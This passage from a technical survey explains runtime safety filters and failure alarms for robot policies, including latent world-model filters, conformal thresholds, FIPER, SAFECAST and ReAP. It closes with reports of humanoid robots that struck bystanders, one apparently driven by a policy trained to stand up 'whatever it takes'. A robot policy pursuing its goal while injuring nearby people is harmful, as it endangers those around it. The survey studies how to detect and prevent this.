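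- When the camera images arrived late, the new filter still prevented many failures. The best of the others prevented half as many.

The new filter takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 18 for the original. That fits within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps a second.

The method has only a weak mathematical guarantee. It limits the share of steps at which the error exceeds the radius, not the share of runs that end in damage. With the tomato settings, the limit for a run of $T$ steps is $0.45 + 17/T$. For 100 steps, or about 7 seconds, the error may exceed the radius at up to 62% of steps, and even this limit holds with a probability of only 75%. The guarantee also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts to change the robot's movements.

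Another approach is to make the world model hallucinate less. Cao and Bansal cite a paper on this by Hansen and Wang (2026), and its title describes hallucination in world models as "predictable and preventable". Cao and Bansal's filter is designed for models that still make some false predictions, but it can react only after one has occurred. With an M&M bag, the difference in movement would have to appear before the sweets began to slide. It would also have to appear in the latent, because the filter can't detect an error in something the encoder leaves out.

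## Hazards a monitor cannot tell apart: the ball-and-block experiment

A latent safety filter can react to an obstacle only if the encoder keeps that obstacle in the latent. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested what happens when the encoder leaves out something the camera plainly shows. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball to a goal through a U-shaped maze with a block in one of its seven free squares. Motion sensors give the ball's position and velocity, but the block appears only in the camera images.

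Each action consists of five pushes in a row. When the filter refuses an action, it makes the ball brake. The researchers count an action as a *hazard* if it leads to contact with a wall or the block, either during the pushes or while the ball brakes afterwards. They recorded 3,000 runs of 60 random actions each, and 16.8% of these actions were hazards. Braking is a dependable backup policy here, since the ball came to rest and touched nothing afterwards in all 2,500 cases the researchers checked.

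The experiment used 600 pairs of scenes to test whether a latent records the block's position. The two scenes in a pair have the same ball position, ball velocity and proposed action, and differ only in where the block is. The action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other, so a good filter should refuse it only in the hazardous one. A filter that used the planner's own latent treated both scenes the same way in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116. The two latents in a pair were almost identical, typically about 100,000 times closer together than latents from different pairs.

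### Same latent, same decision

Let $g(x)$ be what the sensors record in state $x$, and let $E$ be the encoder, so that the latent is $z = E(g(x))$. The filter $r(z,u)$ accepts or refuses action $u$. If two states $x$ and $x'$ have the same latent, then

$$r\big(E(g(x)),u\big) = r\big(E(g(x')),u\big).$$

If the action is safe in one state and a hazard in the other, the filter must be wrong in one of them. A better classifier can't change this, because its input is the same in both states.

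Two states can share a latent for two reasons. The sensors may have recorded the same thing in both, in which case no encoder can distinguish them. Or the recordings may differ but the encoder discards the difference, which a second encoder can then recover from the same images. In the maze, the block is in the images, so the encoder discarded that information.

Watching for longer doesn't always help. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the example of a cart that balances a pole while moving along a track. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and rotation speed but discards the cart's position and speed. Two simulated runs that began with the same pole angle had identical latents throughout, but one cart ran off the track after 1.8 seconds and the other ran off the opposite end after 9.0 seconds. Discarding this information did not make the latents harder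 to predict, so Cao and Bansal's filter, which becomes more cautious when predictions turn out wrong, would have had nothing to react to.

Discarded information is harmless if it has no effect on safety, or if its effect is small enough for the designer to allow for the worst case. For example, if an unrecorded load can make an arm sag by at most 3 cm, the filter can keep the arm 3 cm further from the table. The cart's position has no such limit, because the cart can keep drifting while the pole stays upright.

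An encoder can discard a visible block because its training may not require it to keep the block. Giving every image the same latent would make the next latent trivial to predict, so training usually includes a term that keeps the latents spread out. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026), the source of the maze and its world model, proves that an encoder can keep its latents spread out while retaining only an easily predicted part of the state and discarding the part that a controller needs to correct.

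Their remedy is to train another network that takes the first and last latents of a sequence and predicts which actions the robot took in between. This encourages the encoder to keep whatever the actions can change. The world model's training included this remedy, but the encoder still discarded the block, probably because the ball's actions never move it.

### How much caution a latent forces on a filter

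A filter that cannot separate hazards from safe actions can still avoid the hazards by refusing both. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian measure how many safe actions this would refuse. They sort similar latents into 100 groups and similar actions into 9, because two camera images almost never produce exactly the same latent. Each combination of a latent group and an action group is a *cell*. The *overlap* is the share of recorded safe actions whose cell also contains a recorded hazard.

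Take four cells with invented numbers:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards | Decision if no hazard may pass | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | Accept | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 | Refuse | 30 |
| C | 20 | 0 | Accept | 0 |
| D | 10 | 8 | Refuse | 10 |

The overlap is 40%, because 40 of the 100 safe actions lie in B or D. A filter that makes one decision per cell can stop the hazards in B and D only by refusing both cells, which means refusing at least those 40 safe actions. It need not refuse anything in A or C, so 40% is also enough. The same argument works for any number of cells. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ hazards, the minimum share of safe actions the filter must refuse is

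$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j>0} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Banning all 10 hazards means also refusing 40 safe actions. Accepting cell B would let through 2 of the hazards but reduce the number of refused safe actions to 10.

The overlap depends on cell size. For the planner's latent, it was 96% to 97% with 100 latent groups and 84% to 86% with 200. If every cell contained only one recorded action, the overlap would be zero for any latent, so it is useful only for comparing latents at the same resolution. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within a cell, so it may refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests.

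### Setting a threshold from held-out hazards

The filters in the experiment use such a classifier. It gives each proposed action a score, and the filter refuses the action if the score reaches a threshold. Conformal calibration chooses the threshold from hazards that played no part in training. The researchers set aside 600 runs, 598 of which contained a suitable hazard, and took one hazard from each. For $n$ hazards and a target miss rate $\delta$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

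$$k = \lfloor \delta(n+1) \rfloor = \lfloor 0.02 \times 599 \rfloor = \lfloor 11.98 \rfloor = 11.$$

If a new hazard comes from the same source as the 598, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts the hazard only if its score is among the 11 lowest, so the probability of accepting it is at most 11/599, or about 1.8%. A target of 2% requires at least 49 hazards, because with fewer, $k$ would be zero.

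This argument works for any classifier, however bad. If the scores were random, the filter would still accept no more than 2% of hazards, but it would also refuse about 98% of safe actions. Luo, Zhao and colleagues used the same approach for driver warnings and robotic grasping in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021). They note that even unlimited calibration data can't remove false alarms if safe and unsafe situations receive similar scores.

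The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the calibration hazards and the new hazard is equally likely. This holds if all the hazards are drawn independently from the same source and the designer fixed the classifier before looking at the calibration hazards. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that exchangeability can fail because of the gap between simulation and reality. Moving a robot to a differently furnished home could break it too.

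### Three ways to use the safety labels

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian compared three designs that use the safe and hazard labels at different points in training. The first trains a classifier on the planner's latent and leaves the world model unchanged. The second trains the world model to predict the labels as well as the next latent. The third also leaves the world model unchanged, but trains a separate encoder on the labels. Every filter had a target of 2%.

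| | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

The two values of 2.1% are within the range expected from chance. At almost the same overall miss rate, the filter with the separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the others. The result did not depend on a lucky choice of calibration hazards. In 200 random draws, the middle 80% of refusal rates ran from 14% to 18% for the separate encoder and from 26% to 34% for the planner's latent.

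The separate encoder's advantage is largest for strict targets. At a target of 0.5%, the filter on the planner's latent rejected 55.5% of safe actions, while the filter with the separate encoder rejected 24.7%. At a target of 20%, all three filters rejected about 4%.

Some refusals are due to the classifier, not to missing information. Even with the exact positions of the ball and the block, the same kind of classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than with the separate encoder. The table therefore compares trained filters and doesn't show the best result each latent allows.

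Joint training changed little in the maze, but a similar method worked well for the cart and pole. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian added a training term that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent. The typical error in the recovered position fell from 13.9 cm to 0.6 cm, and the controller imitated its expert as accurately as before. However, their encoders received exact measurements instead of images, and the designer had to know that the cart's position mattered.

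### What an average guarantee leaves open

The filter on the planner's latent met the target by accepting 1.8% of all hazards, but it accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. The guarantee applies only to the average across all hazards. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hazards involve the block. If the filter accepts 15 of those and 3 of the other 900, it accepts 18 in total, or 1.8%. The filter can detect an approaching wall from the ball's position and speed, and its success with walls offsets its failures with the block in the average. A household robot's filter could likewise meet a 2% target for all collisions while accepting a much larger share of those with vases.

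One remedy is to calibrate each kind of hazard separately, which a variant of the method used by Luo and colleagues allows. In the maze, a designer could calculate one threshold from wall hazards and another from block hazards, then use the stricter of the two. This would bring the miss rate for the block down to the target, but a filter that cannot detect the block would have to refuse many more safe actions. The designer would also need at least 49 examples of each kind for a 2% target and would have to know in advance which kinds matter, so part of the problem of listing unwanted effects would remain.

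The 2% is also an average over possible sets of calibration hazards. Lindemann and colleagues explain that the filter's true error rate for any particular set may be somewhat higher or lower, and they give its distribution. With 598 hazards and the 11th smallest score, the error rate has a mean of 1.8% and a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. A guarantee for each individual situation would require further assumptions.

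The guarantee also does not rule out misses that occur together. Luo and colleagues point out that such clusters matter little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but may matter to a company with a large fleet. If a change in lighting hides glass from one robot, it may hide glass from every robot of that model on the same day.

A miss rate also counts a scratched table and a burnt-down kitchen equally. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this "severity-blindness". They address it in filters that adjust their safety margin while the robot works. The filter updates the error rate $\delta$ it aims for by

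$$\delta_{k+1} = \delta_k + \gamma\big(\alpha - e_k(1+\beta c_k)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the long-run target, $\gamma$ the step size and $\beta$ the weight on severity. The term $e_k$ is 1 if the last prediction error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and $c_k$ is the severity of any resulting damage, from 0 to 1. Take $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\beta = 4$. An excessive error that does no damage lowers $\delta$ by 0.045, while one that causes damage of severity 0.5 lowers it by 0.145, so the filter becomes cautious much faster. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, violations were less frequent and less costly than with the standard rule. The rule still limits only long-run averages and, like Overman and Bayati's, reacts to damage only after it has occurred.

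### What happened when the planner was in control

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian then ran the planner with each filter in 150 mazes. In 109 of them, the ball could reach the goal without passing the block. The first two columns of the table cover these 109, and the last two cover all 150. A run ended at the first contact.

| Filter | Goal reached | Stopped before the goal | Ended by hitting a wall | Ended by hitting the block |
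|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Exact positions | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner's latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety latent | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter, while contacts fell from 48% of runs to 7%. The other two learned latents led to even fewer contacts, 4% and 1%, probably in part because their filters stopped the ball so often. The separate encoder therefore gave the best balance between the task and safety. For this test, it used a different classifier, trained together with the encoder, which rejected 19.4% of safe actions in the recorded data instead of 16.1%.

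The 2% guarantee does not cover these runs, because the calibration hazards came from random actions, whereas the planner steers towards a goal and may run into other kinds of hazard. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian leave extending the guarantee to a planner's actions for later work. Even then, the guarantee would apply to each hazardous proposal separately. If a planner made ten hazardous proposals in a run, the chance of the filter accepting at least one could be as high as 20%.

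The evidence also comes from one simulated maze and one world model. The researchers trained the planner's latent and the jointly trained latent only once each. They trained all the encoders and classifiers on earlier labels that did not count contacts during the pushes. A real room would contain many objects that matter, and an encoder trained on labels about one block might discard information about the others.

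### When the camera never recorded the hazard

A separate encoder helped in the maze because the images showed the block. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a real arm on two tasks where the camera doesn't capture the necessary information.

In the first, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and has to lift it before the wax gets hotter than 72°C. An ordinary colour camera shows melting but not temperature. A filter that used only this camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 runs. When the filter also had an infrared camera, it lifted the pan every time.

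In a simulation of the same problem, a vehicle stands on a hot plate and looks burnt in colour images only after it has driven off. The filter trained on these images kept the vehicle on the plate, where it continued to heat up but the damage would never become visible. The filter trained with infrared images drove the vehicle off in time.

Kim and colleagues found that the arm needed the infrared camera only during training. They gave the world model colour images as input but trained it to reconstruct the infrared images too. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 runs using the colour camera alone. It seems to have learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating. But it couldn't measure the temperature, so it lifted the pan earlier and at less consistent temperatures than the filter with infrared input. Lifting too early prevents burning but may leave the wax unmelted.

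To detect such gaps before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate how much an observation reduces uncertainty about whether the present state is safe:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

Here $Y$ is the safe or unsafe label, $X$ is the observation, and $H$ is entropy, as in Seo and colleagues' formula. The result is 0 if the observation gives no information about the label and 1 if it fully determines the label. It was 0.22 for the colour images of the wax and 0.80 for the infrared images. Ordinary accuracy would have hidden much of this difference, because a classifier using colour images was right 87% of the time. When the researchers gave safe and unsafe examples equal weight, its accuracy fell to 63%.

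In the second task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle is either empty or full of rice, and the arm must not spill more than five grains. The camera shows a spill once it has happened but can't show beforehand whether the bottle contains rice. In 50 runs with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

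Kim and colleagues used those 50 spills for conformal calibration with a target of 12%. The arm could then carry out a movement only if its predicted probability of a spill was below 2% for the camera-only model, or below 24% for the model with touch. They tested each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one:

| Filter | Poured from the full bottle | Poured from the empty bottle |
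|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the 12% target for spills. The full and empty bottles looked the same to the camera, so with the camera alone, calibration made the arm pour from the empty bottle almost as rarely as from the full one. Only the touch sensor let it pour from the empty bottle more often.

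## Alarms that predict when an imitation-trained robot will fail

Most of the filters in the last two sections needed recorded examples of spills or collisions. These recordings are expensive and sometimes dangerous to make, and they can't cover every way a robot might fail. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) describes FIPER, an alarm that learns only from successful runs. It monitors policies trained by imitation and predicts during each run whether the robot will fail.

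These policies are *generative*, meaning they can produce different movements from the same camera image. Each time a policy plans, it produces a *chunk* of 8 or 16 actions. The robot carries out the first 4 or 8, and then the policy plans again.

### Two signs of trouble

FIPER's first signal is an unfamiliar observation. It uses two small networks that both receive the policy's compressed version of the camera image. One network, $g$, keeps random weights. The other, $f$, trains on successful runs to reproduce the output of $g$. The score is the difference between their outputs,

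$$s(O) = \|f(O) - g(O)\|,$$

which is small for observations like those in training and usually larger for new ones.

The second signal is the spread among the actions the policy might generate. At each planning step, FIPER draws between 30 and 256 chunks from the policy. For each future moment it sorts the proposed gripper positions into cells and calculates their entropy,

$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

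where $p_c$ is the share of positions in cell $c$. It then adds up the entropies over the chunk.

Suppose an arm can move past a cup on either side. If half of the positions its policy proposes fall in one cell on the left and half in one cell on the right, the entropy is 1 bit. If they are spread evenly over 16 cells between left and right, it is 4 bits. A policy that has learned two good routes is less likely to fail than one with no clear route, so entropy ranks the two cases correctly. Variance would rank them the wrong way round, because two clusters far apart have a larger variance than positions scattered between them.

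FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent planning steps and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. It requires both because either score can be high when the policy is not failing. A policy may cope well with a block of a new size, and it may propose scattered actions in a familiar scene because the people who demonstrated the task moved in different ways. When the researchers used only the current step instead of a window, the alarm flagged most successful runs. When they added up scores from the start of the run, it detected failed runs late, and mainly because those runs lasted longer.

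### Thresholds from successful runs

The researchers set the thresholds by conformal calibration, using 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each physical one. The simplest version ranks the runs by their highest score and picks a threshold from the ranking, much as the ball-and-block filters did with hazards. For 50 runs and an acceptable false-alarm rate of $\delta = 0.1$, the threshold is the 46th smallest of these scores. A new successful run of the same kind has at most a 10% chance of ever exceeding the threshold. The same limit holds for the combined alarm, because it can't go off unless the action score crosses its own threshold.

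Ten runs are very few for this purpose. With $\delta = 0.1$, the threshold is the highest score in the set, and no limit below 1/11 (about 9%) is possible.

A second version with the same guarantee lets the threshold vary over the run. FIPER's main results use a threshold that also varies but is set separately for each time step. The guarantee doesn't cover this version, because each of the many steps in a run is another chance to cross the threshold.

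### What FIPER caught

The tests covered five tasks. In simulation, one arm sorted blocks into boxes, another stacked blocks, and a third robot pushed a T-shaped object into position. On physical robots, an arm folded a rope into a pretzel and a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. To provoke failures, the researchers changed conditions such as the size of the blocks, the twist in the rope or the chair's starting position.

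The table gives averages over the five tasks. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left unflagged, so guessing scores 50%. The last column shows when the first alarm came, on average, in the failures each method caught, as a share of the maximum run length.

| Alarm | Signal | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Balanced accuracy | Time of alarm |
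|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, main version | Observations and actions | 92% | 35% | 78% | 30% |
| FIPER, guaranteed varying threshold | The same | 72% | 16% | 78% | 47% |
| FIPER, guaranteed constant threshold | The same | 59% | 13% | 73% | 45% |
| logpZO | Unlikely observations | 55% | 16% | 69% | 35% |
| STAC | Successive plans that disagree | 52% | 17% | 68% | 42% |
| RND-A | Unfamiliar actions | 43% | 20% | 62% | 34% |
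| PCA-kmeans | Distance from familiar observations | 99% | 76% | 61% | 9% |

The main version catches more failures than the guaranteed ones, and earlier, but it flags about a third of successful runs. Even the guaranteed versions raised false alarms more often than their targets of 1% to 10%. Römer and colleagues explain that the guarantee holds only if test runs are like those used for calibration, whereas many were in altered scenes. They also used the same successful runs for training and calibration, which violates an assumption of the proof.

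FIPER did best on the physical robots, with a balanced accuracy of 96% on the chair task and 85% on the pretzel task, though each figure comes from only 20 runs. On the task with the T-shaped object, it raised an alarm in more than half of the successful runs. The researchers chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat high.

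### Why successes cannot limit misses

Calibration on successes and calibration on hazards limit different errors:

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{success}) \le \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{failure}) \le \delta.$$

FIPER's guaranteed versions limit false alarms, and the filters in the ball-and-block experiment limited missed failures. Neither limit is enough on its own, because an alarm that never goes off meets the first but misses every failure, and one that always goes off meets the second but flags every success.

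An alarm can meet both limits only if its scores separate successful runs from failed ones well enough. Suppose the threshold must be at least 0.7 to flag no more than 5% of successes, but at most 0.4 to miss no more than 5% of failures. No threshold meets both conditions. With a better score, the minimum might be 0.4 and the maximum 0.7, and any threshold in that range would work.

Römer and colleagues could not offer a limit on missed failures because that would require recorded failures, which they chose not to rely on. Two systems from 2026 use failed runs, but only to train the score. They set their thresholds from successful runs, so they don't limit missed failures either.

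### SAFECAST: training on altered scenes

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier detector, SAFE, which trains a small network to predict failure from the internal activity of a vision-language-action model. SAFE's thresholds become unreliable when the robot works in conditions unlike those used for calibration, as FIPER's did.

SAFECAST keeps the same detector but changes its data by using *contrast sets*, which are altered versions of a task. If the task is to put a cube in a bowl, the researchers might place a soft toy beside the cube or reword the instruction as "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". They then run the policy again, since it may behave differently, and add the new runs to both the training and the calibration data.

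The table compares the detectors by F1 score, averaged over a range of thresholds. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Policy | SAFE | SAFECAST | Flagging every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, physical arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, physical arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

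SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every row. But on the physical arm with π0, an alarm that flagged every run would have scored higher than both. F1 does not count successes that an alarm correctly leaves unflagged, and judging from the scores, about 58% of those runs failed. If only 5% had failed, flagging every run would have scored below 0.10. F1 is therefore a poor measure of whether an alarm would be useful on a robot that usually succeeds.

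Adding many other kinds of alteration generally worked less well than using only extra objects and reworded instructions. A detector trained in simulation and calibrated on physical runs performed better with π0 than one that used only the smaller set of physical runs, scoring 0.52 compared with 0.48. Rajaprakash and colleagues caution that performance may still fall when the robot meets a change that the contrast sets don't cover, and that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee.

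### ReAP: predicting the result of an action

FIPER and SAFE judge a run by what the robot observes and how its policy responds. A scene can look normal when the next movement is about to ruin the task. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, therefore add a prediction of what the proposed action will lead to. Their system, ReAP, has two parts:

1. A *detector* compresses the camera images into a latent and estimates the risk of failure in the present scene. It learns from both successful and failed runs.
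2. A *predictor* takes this latent and the proposed actions, usually ten of them, and predicts the latent that will follow. The detector's final stage then estimates the risk in that predicted scene.

ReAP raises an alarm if either risk exceeds its threshold. For training, the researchers give every step of a successful run a risk of 0. They don't know when a failed run went wrong, so they raise its risk steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

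The predictor uses the actions. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another run of the same task, its balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. The predictor and the detector also did not always catch the same failures. In one test with OpenVLA, 17 of 75 failures triggered only the predictor and 4 triggered only the detector.

In four simulated comparisons, ReAP scored highest on a measure that combines accuracy with early warning. Its advantage over FIPER came mostly from timing. In three of the four, FIPER had slightly higher balanced accuracy but raised its alarms later.

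On a physical robot with two arms, the researchers tested three tasks with 40 runs each. The last three columns give balanced accuracy.

| Task | Policy's success rate | ReAP | FIPER | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a cloth | 60% | 71% | 51% | 69% |
| Stack plates | 75% | 90% | 76% | 89% |
| Pick up cubes | 50% | 80% | 80% | 68% |

ReAP was best or tied for best among these three on every task, although SAFE came close on two. Liu and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each task. When they tested ReAP in simulation on tasks it had not been trained on, its balanced accuracy was only 68%.

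### Why most alarms may be false

The robots in these tests failed often, which makes the alarms look more dependable than they would be on a robot that is ready for use. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successful runs. If 500 of 1,000 runs fail, it gives 400 true alarms and 25 false ones, so 94% of its alarms are right. If only 50 fail, it gives 40 true alarms and about 48 false ones, so fewer than half are right.

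In general, if a share $p$ of runs fail, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{c\,p}{c\,p + f\,(1-p)},$$

where $c$ is the share of failures caught and $f$ the share of successes flagged. The next table applies measured rates to 1,000 runs with 50 failures. The ReAP rates come from a single test of 150 runs per policy. FIPER's come from different tasks, so the table doesn't rank the two systems.

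| Alarm | Failures caught | Successes flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 80% | 5% | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| FIPER, main version | 92% | 35% | 46 | 333 | 12% |
| ReAP with OpenVLA | 83% | 28% | 41 | 266 | 13% |
| ReAP with π0 | 85% | 3% | 43 | 32 | 57% |

When failures are rare, reducing false alarms does more to make an alarm trustworthy than catching the last few failures. In the example, raising the catch rate from 80% to 100% would increase the share of correct alarms only from 46% to 51%, while halving the false alarms would increase it to 63%. FIPER would probably raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use than in these tests, because the researchers altered many of the test scenes.

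### A broken vase can count as a success

All three systems learn from labels that record whether the task succeeded. In Römer and colleagues' tests, a pretzel run succeeds if the rope has three crossings within 70 planning steps, and a sorting run succeeds if both blocks are in the right boxes in time. Liu and colleagues use only the final outcome of each run, and Rajaprakash and colleagues label runs as successes or failures. None of the three papers describes a separate label for damage to other things, so a run in which the arm folds the pretzel correctly but knocks over a nearby vase would count as a success.

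A run in which the robot breaks a vase can make the alarm less sensitive. FIPER would learn to treat a toppled vase as familiar. With ten calibration runs and $\delta = 0.1$, the threshold equals the highest score in the calibration set, so a single run with a broken vase could raise the threshold above the score of every similar accident. ReAP would learn to give the broken vase a risk of 0.

An alarm might still react to a broken vase by chance, because the scene looks strange. FIPER is less likely to do so than a detector of unfamiliar scenes alone, because it also requires scattered actions, so it raises no alarm if the policy keeps folding the rope confidently. The vase may not even affect FIPER's check for unfamiliar scenes. The policy's encoder filters out details irrelevant to the task, which Römer and colleagues consider an advantage, and a vase beside the rope may be one of those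 details.

Some benchmarks described earlier record damage or unsafe behaviour separately from success. SafeLife scores disturbed patterns apart from the task reward, and BeSafe-Bench counts runs that are both successful and unsafe. Researchers could use such labels to train a detector like ReAP's to assign a high risk to any run that damages something, even if the robot finishes its task.

Another approach is to monitor a stated safety condition instead of task success. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates quantities such as distance and clearance from camera images, then checks conditions such as "the clearance has stayed above the minimum for the last ten steps". The monitor outputs a lower bound on the safety margin, calibrated so that the true margin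 falls below the bound no more often than a chosen rate. An operator can combine conditions in new ways without retraining the monitor, as long as the conditions use quantities and time spans chosen beforehand.

That monitor evaluates what has already happened. In *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) forecast whether a system will violate such a condition, with a separate range of outcomes for each thing it might do next. A car at a junction would have separate ranges for turning left, turning right and going straight, so a dangerous option isn't averaged with safer ones. Either method could protect the vase, but only if somebody has written down that the arm must keep clear of it.

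### Is there time to act?

FIPER's average alarm comes 30% of the way through the longest permitted run, but this doesn't show how long before the failure it comes. A robot may drop a plate after 10% of the run and spend the rest of it trying to pick up the pieces. To measure the warning itself, Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model estimate when each failure began in simulated runs, then compared that moment with the first alarm:

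| Alarm | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 49% of the run too late | 18% of the run too late |
| ReAP | 8% of the run early | 4.5% of the run early |

These are averages over the failures that each alarm caught, and the starting points are rough estimates. The OpenVLA comparison also puts FIPER at a disadvantage, because OpenVLA normally produces a single action and the researchers had to generate the alternatives artificially. With π0, some other methods warned even earlier than ReAP, but their balanced accuracy was close to chance.

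In a task that takes 30 seconds, ReAP's average lead would be 2.4 seconds with OpenVLA and 1.4 seconds with π0. That is enough to stop a slow arm but hardly enough for a person to look at the scene and decide what to do. Computing the alarms also takes time. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, each FIPER check took 225 milliseconds, including the policy's own planning. An arm moving at 0.2 m/s travels 4.5 cm in that time. ReAP's detector took 10 milliseconds. Its predictor added 14 milliseconds to the policy's planning and finished before the arm carried out the new actions.

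Unlike the latent safety filters, these alarms don't compute a recovery, so the designer has to decide what the robot does after an alarm. For an arm folding a rope, the simplest response is to stop, which wastes a few seconds if the alarm is false. An arm that stops while tilting a bottle keeps pouring, so it would have to turn the bottle upright first. Retreating also requires a path clear of other fragile objects, and the policy may struggle to resume afterwards, as it did with the Skittles.

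Asking a person allows for better judgement, but each false alarm takes up that person's time. If each check takes two minutes, the 88 alarms in the worked example would take almost three hours per 1,000 runs. At FIPER's measured rates, 379 alarms would take more than twelve hours. If pausing is safe, a robot could reduce this time by pausing first and calling someone only if the risk stays high.

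Where failures could endanger people or damage expensive items, Römer and colleagues suggest raising the alarm when either signal exceeds its threshold. With the constant threshold, this version caught 93% of failures and raised the alarm earlier, on average 20% of the way through the run. It also raised false alarms in 57% of successful runs, which might be tolerable if the robot responds by slowing down, but not if it calls a person.

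The experiments tested the alarms rather than these responses. Liu and colleagues let the robot carry on after every alarm in their physical trials so that they could compare all the methods on the same runs. Rajaprakash and colleagues leave human intervention for future work. We therefore still do not know how many failures a timely stop or a call for help would have prevented.

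## Humanoid robots that injured bystanders, and why stopping is not enough

A robot arm folding a rope can stop and stay where it is when an alarm goes off, but a two-legged humanoid has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so stopping it abruptly can cause an accident. Humanoids have hit people at several public performances in China, and some kept moving after falling or hitting someone.

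### The fall in February 2026

Futurism (2026) describes a video of a G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree Robotics, performing for a crowd in China. The robot loses its balance, and a man who appears to be its operator tries to grab it. As it hits the ground, it thrashes its arms and legs and strikes him in the nose. Later he squats with his nose bleeding.

Eren Chen, who says he works for Booster Robotics, another humanoid maker, shared the footage on X on 18 February. He wrote that Unitree's robot "is trained to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall" and that it had kicked the man while trying to get up. If he does work for Booster, he may know this kind of policy well, but he is also commenting on a competitor.

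His explanation is unconfirmed. Futurism gives no reply from Unitree and cites no investigation. It does mention other videos in which G1 robots often, but not always, thrashed after falling. That fits Chen's account, but a fallen robot can thrash for other reasons:

- It may carry on with its routine. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) describes a robot that tripped at a school sports day in Xinjiang in May and then threw kung-fu kicks at the performers around it.
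- A policy trained to move with its feet on the floor may behave erratically without that contact. VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* reports on a video of a larger Unitree robot, the H1, flailing violently. Its owner said that his team had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. Nobody has independently verified the clip.

A log of which policy was running and the commands it sent to the joints would help distinguish these explanations. The remedies also differ, since a better reward for getting up would not help a robot that was still performing its dance.

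### Kicks at performances and a lost connection

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang kicked a boy in the abdomen. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* (2026) records that he was not seriously harmed, that there were no clear barriers, that the robot was likely a G1, and that the exact cause was not established. RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, reports the parents' complaint that staff were operating the robot. Even if they were, a learned policy may have controlled the joints, because an operator can select a kick by remote control and the robot can then carry it out itself.

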